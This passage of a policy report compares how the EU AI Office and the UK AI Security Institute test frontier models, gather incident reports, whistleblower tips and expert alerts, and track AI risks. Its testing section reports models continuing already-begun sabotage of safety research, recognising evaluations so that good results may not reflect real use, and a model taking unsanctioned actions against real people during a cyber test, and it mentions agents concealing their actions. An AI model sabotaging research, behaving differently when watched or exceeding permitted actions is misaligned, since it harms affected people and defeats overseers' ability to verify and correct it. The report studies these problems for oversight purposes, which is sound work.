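The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the AI Act, but only if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate the risks it poses across the EU, particularly after the scientific panel sends a qualified alert. When investigating systemic risk, the Office could test the model without waiting for the company's documents.

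The Office must consult the Board of member states before an evaluation but does not need the Board's consent. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Office needs access to the model, the Commission sends the company a request in much the same form as a request for information.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which also contains the confidentiality rules for formal proceedings, goes into more detail. The Commission can demand:

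- the model's weights and source code;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more if necessary;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

The access an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An API might be enough to test whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon. An evaluator who wants to know what happens inside the model as it answers would probably need the weights.

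The regulation also covers ways a company could formally comply but still make testing difficult. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, since a thorough evaluation may involve thousands of runs, which a slow connection could make impractical. It can also require the company to stop logging the Commission's activity, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A company that could read the test questions might train its next model on them, and the Office would then have to write new ones.

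The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf in three ways. It can publish an open call and keep a list of suitable experts, from which it can choose without another competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can hire contractors under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a company, any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban could have left the Commission with few candidates, because one of the main ways to gain experience of testing unreleased models is to work for the companies that make them. The company under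 evaluation can object to an expert and give reasons, but it cannot veto the choice.

The Commission could act quickly on test results. If the evidence points to a breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping the model off the market.

By early December 2026 there was no public record of an evaluation under Article 92. The Office had started formal enforcement with the August information requests. In a compliance case, such requests come first because the Office can test a model only if the company's answers are inadequate. The Office may also have begun an evaluation without outsiders knowing, because Article 92 does not require it to announce one.

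It is less clear how early the Office can test a model. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That exemption concerns what companies do in their laboratories, so it does not directly contradict Stan. A company could still use it to argue that the Office has nothing to evaluate until the model is on the market, and the Commission has not publicly tested that argument.

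### Access by agreement in the UK

AISI began as a taskforce on frontier AI, which the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Regulators therefore remained responsible for dealing with discrimination by AI systems, although the white paper had treated fairness and safety as parts of one framework.

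In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Companies often give it access to models before releasing them. AISI also has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research.

Under such agreements, the company can decide how much AISI sees. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one part of its cheating study because it lacked full access to their written reasoning. The AI Office could demand that kind of access and seek a fine if the company refused.

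A company can also stop cooperating altogether. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

The AI minister told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. By then, AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The statement did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI later tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, so at least one of the two companies resumed cooperation.

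The dispute was therefore short, at least for Anthropic. But ministers had to negotiate for something they had previously received routinely, and they thought it worth involving the US government. The British government could apparently only try to persuade a leading company that refused, which helps explain why ministers have since sought legal powers of access.

AISI publishes much of what it learns, including individual evaluations and research papers. Its trends report of December 2025 was its first public overview of two years of tests. The government's factsheet, *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. In June 2026 AISI released parts of the software behind its tests, adding to Inspect, a toolkit it had already made public.

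Other testers can reuse the software and criticise the methods, but they learn less about how companies respond. AISI can warn a company privately about a weakness before release, and the public may never find out whether the company fixed it.

### When a model recognises a test

AISI tests whether models misbehave without being asked to. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model acts as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the researchers check whether it sabotages AI safety research. They chose this setting because a model that secretly sabotaged such research could undermine the work meant to keep later models safe. They applied the method to four models and also studied whether the models could distinguish a test from real use.

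In a later round, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and several other Claude models. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then gave the models work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would carry on with it:

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
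| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

These rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how often sabotage would happen in a real company, where a model would rarely start from a half-finished act of sabotage. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6, so newer models do not necessarily do worse. AISI cautioned that its methods were still developing and mentioned growing "evaluation awareness" as a concern.

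*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The model may write down its suspicion, or the suspicion may be detectable only inside the model. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported new evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

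A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done otherwise, so that figure does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. Anthropic's measure is closer to what a testing office needs, because it is based on signs inside the model that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. Cheema reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse.

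Bad test results are now easier for a testing office to interpret than good ones. If a model misbehaves even when it suspects a test, the office has found a real problem. But good behaviour may be a response to the test itself, so the office can't be sure that the model would behave as well for a customer. AISI's finding of no unprompted sabotage is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

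Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with this problem. It warns that without this access, governments may soon struggle to verify a company's claims that it can keep its models under control. Apollo has an interest in evaluators getting more access, but its argument is sound at least on this point, because reading a model's answers will not reveal suspicions it does not write down.

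The EU regulation already lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and internal state, but AISI would have to persuade each company to provide that access. Even with full access, the testers would need specialists who can interpret what they find. Anthropic had difficulty measuring the effect on its own model, which suggests that the methods are not yet reliable.

Tests can also harm people outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI test. AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's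 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Several AISI teams worked on these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If the AI Office wants to run similar tests itself, it will need security engineers as well as people who understand AI models.

### Staff and contractors

The AI Office had more than 140 staff at its launch in May 2024, according to EUbusiness' *EU's new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Commission's web page now lists more than 125. Most of these people do not test models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people. The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September, so the two reports probably describe the same team.

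This unit identifies systemic risks and works out how to test for them. The regulation and compliance unit helps with investigations. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, whose role is to ensure that its work on models is scientifically sound.

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. The comparison with the EU is rough, because some of these specialists do research that doesn't involve testing new models, and the EU figure may include non-technical staff. AISI also has a simpler job because it does not enforce a law. The EU's staff have to read safety frameworks and model reports, talk to companies and assess the answers to formal requests. In August alone, requests went to more than 30 companies, almost one for each person in the EU unit.

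Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, criticized the EU's pace and said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times found that limited staff and money had held enforcement back.

A small unit can do more if it hires contractors. Few governments could keep permanent specialists in every relevant subject, from virology to software security, and an office may need some of them for only a few weeks a year. Contractors may also be easier to find, since an expert might accept a short contract but not a career as an EU official. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

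This would be close to the division of work that Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021. AISI's published software makes it cheaper, because a contractor does not have to build every test from scratch.

But the Office still needs enough experts of its own to choose the tests and recognise a bad result. In the cheating study, AISI's researchers revised their automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had identified by hand. If a contractor had skipped that work, an official without technical training might not have noticed. Contractors also take much of what they learn with them when they leave, which matters more when models change every few months.

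Using outside experts also makes security harder, because each organisation that handles a model's weights is another place from which they could be stolen. The regulation requires these experts to protect confidential information, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. The Commission could reduce the remaining risk by making contractors work on a secure system that it or the company controls, but the Office would then need staff to run or inspect that system.

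Contractors are best suited to specialised tests that the Office can plan well in advance. They are less suitable for urgent questions about a new model, unless the Commission has already chosen them. A company's model report may reach the Office only on the day of release, or later. If the Office began looking for a contractor only after finding something alarming in the report, people could be using the model for months before anyone tested it for the EU.

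## Incident reports, complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

Once a model is in use, its users, the firms that build products on it and the developer's own staff may run into problems that officials never thought to test for. The EU has set up ways for all of them to tell the AI Office what they know, and a panel of independent scientists can send it formal warnings. EU law also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The UK has no general requirement of that kind.

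### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

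The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies had complained about the confusion. For example, if a man who is already ill has a breakdown after talking to a chatbot every night for a month, the developer has to decide whether the chatbot "indirectly" led to it.

The definition covers only harm that has happened. If an AI agent gets into a power station's controls and an engineer disconnects it before it does any damage, there may be nothing to report.

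Article 55 requires a provider whose model poses systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. *Recital 115* of the Act refers to incidents caused by "the development or use" of a model, so harm from an internal test can count. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

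### The deadlines

The voluntary Code of Practice (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines "without undue delay" as a number of days. Article 73 of the Act sets similar time limits for high-risk AI systems.

| What happened | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
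| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for a "widespread infringement" that affects people in several countries |

In a hypothetical case, someone uses an AI agent on 1 March to break into a water company's network and steal customer records. On 4 March, the company tells the developer of the underlying model that the model was involved. The developer has signed the Code, which gives it five days, until 9 March, to send the AI Office an initial report.

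On 5 March, the developer learns that the agent also damaged the pumps beyond repair and cut off a town's water. The Code's two-day limit for infrastructure runs from the day the developer learned that its model was involved in the incident, so the report is due on 6 March. If a hospital patient dies because of the lost supply, the ten-day limit runs out on 14 March, and the developer could meet it by updating the report it has already sent.

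In the initial report, the developer must state when the incident happened, who was harmed, how events unfolded and how the model was involved. It must also state what it has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. If the developer doesn't yet know something, it can say so.

Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. After an initial report on 6 March, updates would be due by 3 April and 1 May. If the developer finishes its corrective measures on 10 May, its final report is due within 60 days, by 9 July. That report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The Office would learn of the attack within days but might not receive this full analysis for four months.

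Neither Article 55 nor the Code gives the Office a deadline for responding or obliges it to act.

### Where incident reporting can fail

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. The Code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. These methods will work less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer may never see what people do with them.

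Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, still have the duty in Article 55 but are not committed to the Code's deadlines, so the Office would have to argue in each case about what "undue delay" means.

A developer could try to avoid the five-day deadline for cyberattacks by arguing that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it also causes one of the harms listed in the Act. That list does not mention cyberattacks, and under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

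### The separate duty for high-risk systems

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to report incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. Companies must report as soon as they establish a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the time limits in the table.

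These time limits generally start when the company learns of the incident, whereas the Code's start when the developer learns that its model was involved. This makes sense for a company several steps removed from the harm, but a developer could read about an incident in the news weeks before its deadline starts to run.

After reporting, the company must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if it takes no action. If five products in five countries fail in the same way, the Commission would be better placed than any national authority to notice that they all use the same model.

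Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office will itself receive some serious incident reports under the Omnibus.

The Commission's information will have gaps. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law, because device makers already report injuries under other rules. An official studying harm from AI in hospitals would therefore need other sources.

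It is also unclear whether Article 73, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, already binds anyone. The Omnibus delays most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. Few companies are likely to build a reporting system for products whose other rules don't yet apply.

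The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission (2025) published only a draft that September. The draft is meant to match the OECD's international framework for reporting AI incidents and does not cover the Article 55 duty. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but no final version is readily available.

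### Complaints from the public

Any person or organisation can complain to the AI Office about an AI system that the Office alone supervises. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the suspected breach. People can write in any official EU language and attach documents, but they have to give their names and contact details.

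For example, a woman who finds that an image generator on a very large platform has produced sexual images of her could use this form. The Office would give her a reference number, keep the complaint confidential and tell her if it fell outside its remit. With her consent, it could also pass the complaint to a national authority.

The Commission's description of the tool mentions no deadline for a decision like the four-month one for requests from national authorities.

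The public also cannot use the form to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. A researcher who suspected that a developer had hidden a serious incident would have to write to the Office informally or go to the press. The restriction spares the Office many complaints about training data and copyright from people with no inside knowledge. But it excludes academics and campaigners who test models, some of whom know more about a model's faults than the companies that build on it.

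### Complaints from companies that build on a model

The Act calls a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model a downstream provider. These companies can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission published instructions in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), two days before its enforcement powers took effect. The complainant must show that it qualifies, describe the facts and explain which rule the developer broke, then email a signed form to the Office. It cannot complain anonymously.

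In the earlier example of a hiring tool that unfairly rejects women, the firm behind the tool could complain to the Office if it had asked the model's developer for the documentation the Act requires and received almost nothing. The firm may have tested the model on thousands of real applications, so it could supply evidence that neither the developer nor the Office has.

The firm might still keep quiet because it depends on the developer for access to the model, and even if the Office handles the complaint confidentially, the developer may be able to guess who made it. The risk is greater for a start-up whose only product is built on one model than for a large customer, which can switch to another.

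A company harmed by someone else's model has no right to use this channel unless it also builds on that model. If an AI agent hacked a bank, the bank would know a lot about what the agent did, but it would have to go to the police, its own regulators or the developer.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders know things customers can't see, such as a test result a company left out of its model report. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people professionally connected to a developer can send the AI Office documents and information in any EU language, anonymously or under their own name. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is.

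The whistleblower tool opened in late November 2025. Its permitted users include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). Unlike the public form, it covers developers of general-purpose models as well as the AI systems that the Office supervises. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* confirms that the tool also covers some organisations that only use such systems.

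People who used the Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool in its first eight months took a legal risk, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not protect them from retaliation until 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported. The Commission acknowledged this gap and relied on encryption to keep their identities secret, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

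The directive now bars employers from punishing people who report breaches, for example by dismissing or demoting them. But it is a European employment protection, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California for American companies, so they would probably find it hard to rely on it against their employer. Anonymity therefore matters more to them than the law, but it is easily lost. If only six people saw a test result, the company can quickly work out who might have sent it to Brussels.

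The Code of Practice offers some further protection. Its examples of a healthy company culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who in good faith gives authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, the Office might find it difficult to punish a company for ignoring one.

The Commission promises to update whistleblowers on the progress of their reports. No public count of those reports is readily available, so outsiders can't tell whether people in AI companies trust the reporting tool enough to use it.

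### The scientific panel

The AI Office can also hear from outside experts who follow many models at once. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for a scientific panel of up to 60 people, who serve renewable two-year terms. Every country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area must have at least one national on the panel, if suitable candidates apply, and no more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries.

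The quotas help the panel reflect the whole EU, but they allow a full panel to include at most 12 experts from the rest of the world, including the United States and Britain, where many specialists in testing frontier models live.

The Commission accepted applications for the scientific panel from June to September 2025 but did not appoint the 60 members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). That was two months before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

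The panel's members recommend a chair and vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names them as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat together.

During their term, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that also covers relevant facts about close family. The ban on contracts doesn't apply before the term, so an expert could join soon after leaving an AI company. The Commission accepts that risk so it can recruit people who have seen how these companies work.

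### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Article 90, as published on ai-act-law.eu, allows the panel to send one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

Panel members can start preparing an alert at any time without asking the Office. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give reasons. More than half of all panel members must approve it, so an alert needs 31 votes when the panel is at full strength. The panel then sends it through a secure interface.

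The Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order measures. It must inform the Board of member states before it acts. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can delay the start by asking for more information before deciding.

A majority vote protects companies from an alert based on one member's hunch. It could also be too slow for an urgent risk, because 31 people with other jobs have to read the evidence and vote. The panel's rules of procedure must provide for silent votes, in which members who don't object count as agreeing, which could save time.

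The panel may also struggle to gather evidence. The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, to ask the Commission to demand information from a company. The Office can still refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the lead member and two colleagues can see what the company sends, so the other members might have to vote on an alert without having read the most important documents.

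Another weakness is that the rules provide for paying panel members for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for alerts they start themselves. The panel is most useful when it finds something the Office has missed, and members would have to do that work in their spare time.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the panel had issued an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but can hold back those that would reveal trade secrets, so a confidential alert is possible. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, does not mention an alert. It reports that members had contributed questions to the Office's requests for information about the 2026 incidents, and that the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on subjects such as cyber risk.

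The questions suggest that the panel can influence the Office without a formal vote. That is quicker, but the Office can ignore the advice. An alert would at least force it to decide within a set time.

### Near misses and the burden of reporting

Britain has no general law that requires companies to report AI incidents, though other laws cover some cases. If a robot injures a factory worker, for instance, the employer may have to report the injury to the workplace safety regulator. The report is required because someone was hurt at work, and no one has to record what the AI did. An official who wanted to count injuries from AI would have to search records made for another purpose.

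The 2023 white paper raised the idea of recording AI failures and near misses, as other safety-critical sectors do. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and can have the same causes, so people who study them can fix a fault before it causes serious harm. The government returned to near misses in its October 2026 plan, and MPs have called for mandatory reporting.

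Workplace safety shows how such a system can work. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which runs British research laboratories, tells staff to report every near miss to its own safety teams, which investigate it. By law, STFC must also notify the national regulator of certain accidents and "dangerous occurrences", and send a report within 15 days. The law lists these occurrences, and some are reportable even if nobody is hurt.

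The EU has not gone that far for AI. Under the Code, a developer's report on a serious incident must include any near misses that seem connected to it. If there has been no serious incident, the developer has no such report to file, so the Office might not learn of a series of near misses until a later case injures someone.

If companies had to report every near miss, and 30 of them each reported one a week, the Office would receive 1,560 reports a year, or about 43 for each person in its 36-person AI safety unit. Filling in the forms would also take time that the companies' engineers could have spent fixing the faults. Some companies would have to report the same event to California and New York as well, with different deadlines.

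The objection that reporting is a burden is weaker for serious incidents, because the Code lets companies leave gaps in the first report, match the level of detail to the severity and combine several similar incidents in one report. Under-reporting is the greater danger, because reporting takes a company staff time and may lead to an investigation, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Vague definitions make it easier for a company to persuade itself that an event doesn't count as a serious incident.

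A short list of dangerous occurrences would be a sensible compromise for AI. It could include a model leaving its test environment or an outsider copying a model's weights, even if no one was harmed. Companies would keep records of lesser near misses, and officials could ask to see them. The Office could compare a company's reports with complaints, whistleblowers' accounts and the news, and ask why an incident was missing.

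Even a good list would depend on companies noticing what their models do. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a statement on the Hugging Face break-in by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In it, panel member Qinghua Lu says that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage risk partly through incident reporting, but that such practices may not be enough as AI agents become harder to monitor. Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit another plane, but a developer whose agent has concealed what it did may not know there was anything to report.

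## Tracking risks, trends and the performance of regulators

Test results, incident reports and complaints reach different officials at different times. The British government gave its central risk team the job of working out which ones describe the same problem, how serious it is and who should deal with it, so that ministers can act on them. The AI Office in Brussels does similar work for general-purpose models. Both also need to know whether regulators can apply the rules, so they have to collect information about the regulators as well as about AI.

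### How the UK risk register works

The UK's science department set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. Its main tool was a register of AI risks that could affect the UK. The government wanted the team to identify, assess and rank risks, find out who was responsible for each one, and propose a remedy if nobody was.

AI in recruitment illustrates each step. The white paper describes an imaginary firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants from their application forms. The software might discriminate against groups that employers tended not to hire in the past.

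The team first has to find out that this is happening. It hears from regulators, companies, campaigners and AISI, and could also use government departments' own lists of AI risks. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to share these lists but does not require them to. All of these sources may miss a biased shortlist, because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision. The team might learn of the problem only when a researcher sends out matching applications under different names.

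Next, the team assesses how many people the risk affects, how badly, and whether regulators are already dealing with it. Saqib Bhatti, then a science and technology minister, told Parliament in February 2024 that the team would look for factors that cut across many risks, such as what models can do. In recruitment, an important factor would be how many firms build their software on the same model. If 200 employers use products with the same fault, all of them could turn down an applicant for the same bad reason.

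The team then ranks the risk against others. The white paper accepted that a "pro-innovation" approach meant tolerating some risk, so a low-ranked risk might stay on the register without anyone intervening.

To find out who is responsible, the team would have to talk to at least three bodies. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data, while the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate oversaw recruitment agencies. Their aims can conflict. To check whether its software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, a firm needs to know applicants' ethnicity, sensitive personal data that it would otherwise have good reason not to collect. The white paper suggested that the three bodies write joint guidance on how to detect bias and check suppliers, and on how a rejected applicant could challenge the decision.

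The team also looked for a "risk owner" within government, according to Bhatti. By early 2024 every department had a lead minister for AI, so the team could at least take the problem to someone senior.

Some problems would still not be any regulator's responsibility. Suppose an employer buys the software for its own hiring and it rejects good applicants more or less at random. No recruitment agency is involved, and if the errors fall equally on everyone, there may be no discrimination either. The team could propose widening a regulator's remit, changing the code that regulators follow or passing a new law. It could also decide that the problem did not need a regulator.

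Outsiders have seen little of this work. In September 2024 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to introduce an AI risk register, and Feryal Clark, a minister in the new Labour government, replied that it had had one since 2023. Lord Vallance answered a similar question in the House of Lords that December. Earlier in the year, another member had asked how many risks were on the register. The government gave no number but said it would start publishing in spring 2024, according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary answers.

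The government has good reason to keep parts of the register secret, since a list of unfixed weaknesses could help attackers. That reason hardly applies to recruitment software. The government already publishes a National Risk Register, based on a classified assessment, for dangers such as floods and pandemics, and it could do the same for AI.

### Scoring a rare catastrophe

Many organisations rank the risks on their registers by multiplying likelihood by impact. The government has not published how it scores AI risks, but a simple example shows how this method would score a rare catastrophe.

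| Hypothetical risk | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Chance × cost | Score on two five-point scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recruitment software | 90% | £50 million | £45 million | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Attack with a virus designed using AI | 0.1% | £100 billion | £100 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The virus is more than twice as serious as the recruitment software when measured in pounds, but only half as serious on the five-point scales. It would cost 2,000 times as much, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high because the scale stops at five. Officials who used these scores would deal with the recruitment software first.

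Using real probabilities and costs fixes that problem only if someone knows the probability. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the virus attack at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The expected cost is £1 billion a year by the first estimate and £1 million a year by the second.

Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the ranking depends on which average an official chooses. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected cost of £500 million, far above the figure for recruitment. But when estimates differ this much, analysts often use the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. That is about 1 in 3,200, which gives an expected cost of £32 million, below the figure for recruitment.

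Experience won't settle the question soon either. Even if the chance of an attack were 1 in 100 a year, there would be a 90% chance of ten years without one. By then, the models would also be very different from the ones the experts had in mind.

The white paper included "high impact but low probability" risks, such as biological attacks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence. A single score is a poor way to record them. It would be more honest to give the range of estimates, explain why they differ, and rank possible catastrophes separately from everyday harms. Ministers could then look for precautions that are worth taking even if the true risk is near the low end of the range.

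Officials can also plan for a specific scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. For example, they can work out how a hospital would cope if an AI agent shut down its computers. The National Risk Register uses scenarios for this kind of planning. According to Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied that the government kept all the risks under review and that the 2025 edition treated AI as a "chronic" risk. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that build up over time, so the category suits the gradual spread of biased software better than the sudden escape of an AI agent.

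### Horizon scanning

A risk register contains only risks that somebody has already thought of. Horizon scanning, a regular search for new developments that may create risks or opportunities, is meant to find risks that are missing from it. The UK government planned to do this by bringing together companies, researchers and other governments, and to pass any new risks to the risk team.

The white paper also suggested tracking the computation used to train large language models, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size. It argued that computation is easier to measure than data or talent, but warned that tracking it would reveal less about who had powerful models if more developers released theirs openly. The EU, unlike the UK, adopted a reporting duty of this kind.

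The EU AI Office is responsible for watching for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models. In November 2026 it reviewed recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. It presented this "stocktaking" to companies and civil society on 16 November (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). The member states' representatives discussed the same subjects two days later (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026).

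Automated research is a sensible subject because it affects how quickly everything else on the list could change. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a risk that officials expected in three years might arrive in one. The Commission has published the subjects of the stocktaking but not its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the Office sees automated research as an urgent problem or a distant one.

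The Office has given such briefings before, as when its safety team described recent technical developments at the Board's third meeting. The people who will apply the rules hear the Office's findings directly, and the Office can act on them itself. This is an advantage over the "measurement body" that Whittlestone and Clark worried about, which would collect data that no department used.

In April 2026 the Commission also discussed a proposal for each company that signed the Code of Practice to forecast when its future models might exceed the highest level of systemic risk that any of its models had reached. The Commission might then combine forecasts from across the industry on computing capacity, more efficient algorithms and the supply of data, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

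Combined forecasts could be very useful to a small office. If most companies expected their models to become much better at biology within a year, the Office could hire virologists before the models arrived. But each company defines its own risk levels, so one company's "level 3" may be another's "level 2", and an average of the dates when they expect to reach a given level would mean little. Forecasts of computing capacity are easier to combine.

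All of these forecasts come from the companies, which may prefer not to reveal how fast they expect to progress. In November, three campaign groups and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify such claims itself, including how much computation companies use. A company's past computation figures would also show how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

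The scientific panel may also provide early warnings. The European Commission says the panel's November discussion covered work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A panel that covered only these familiar subjects could miss a new kind of risk, but the Office invited members to suggest other topics.

### Measuring whether the UK's rules work

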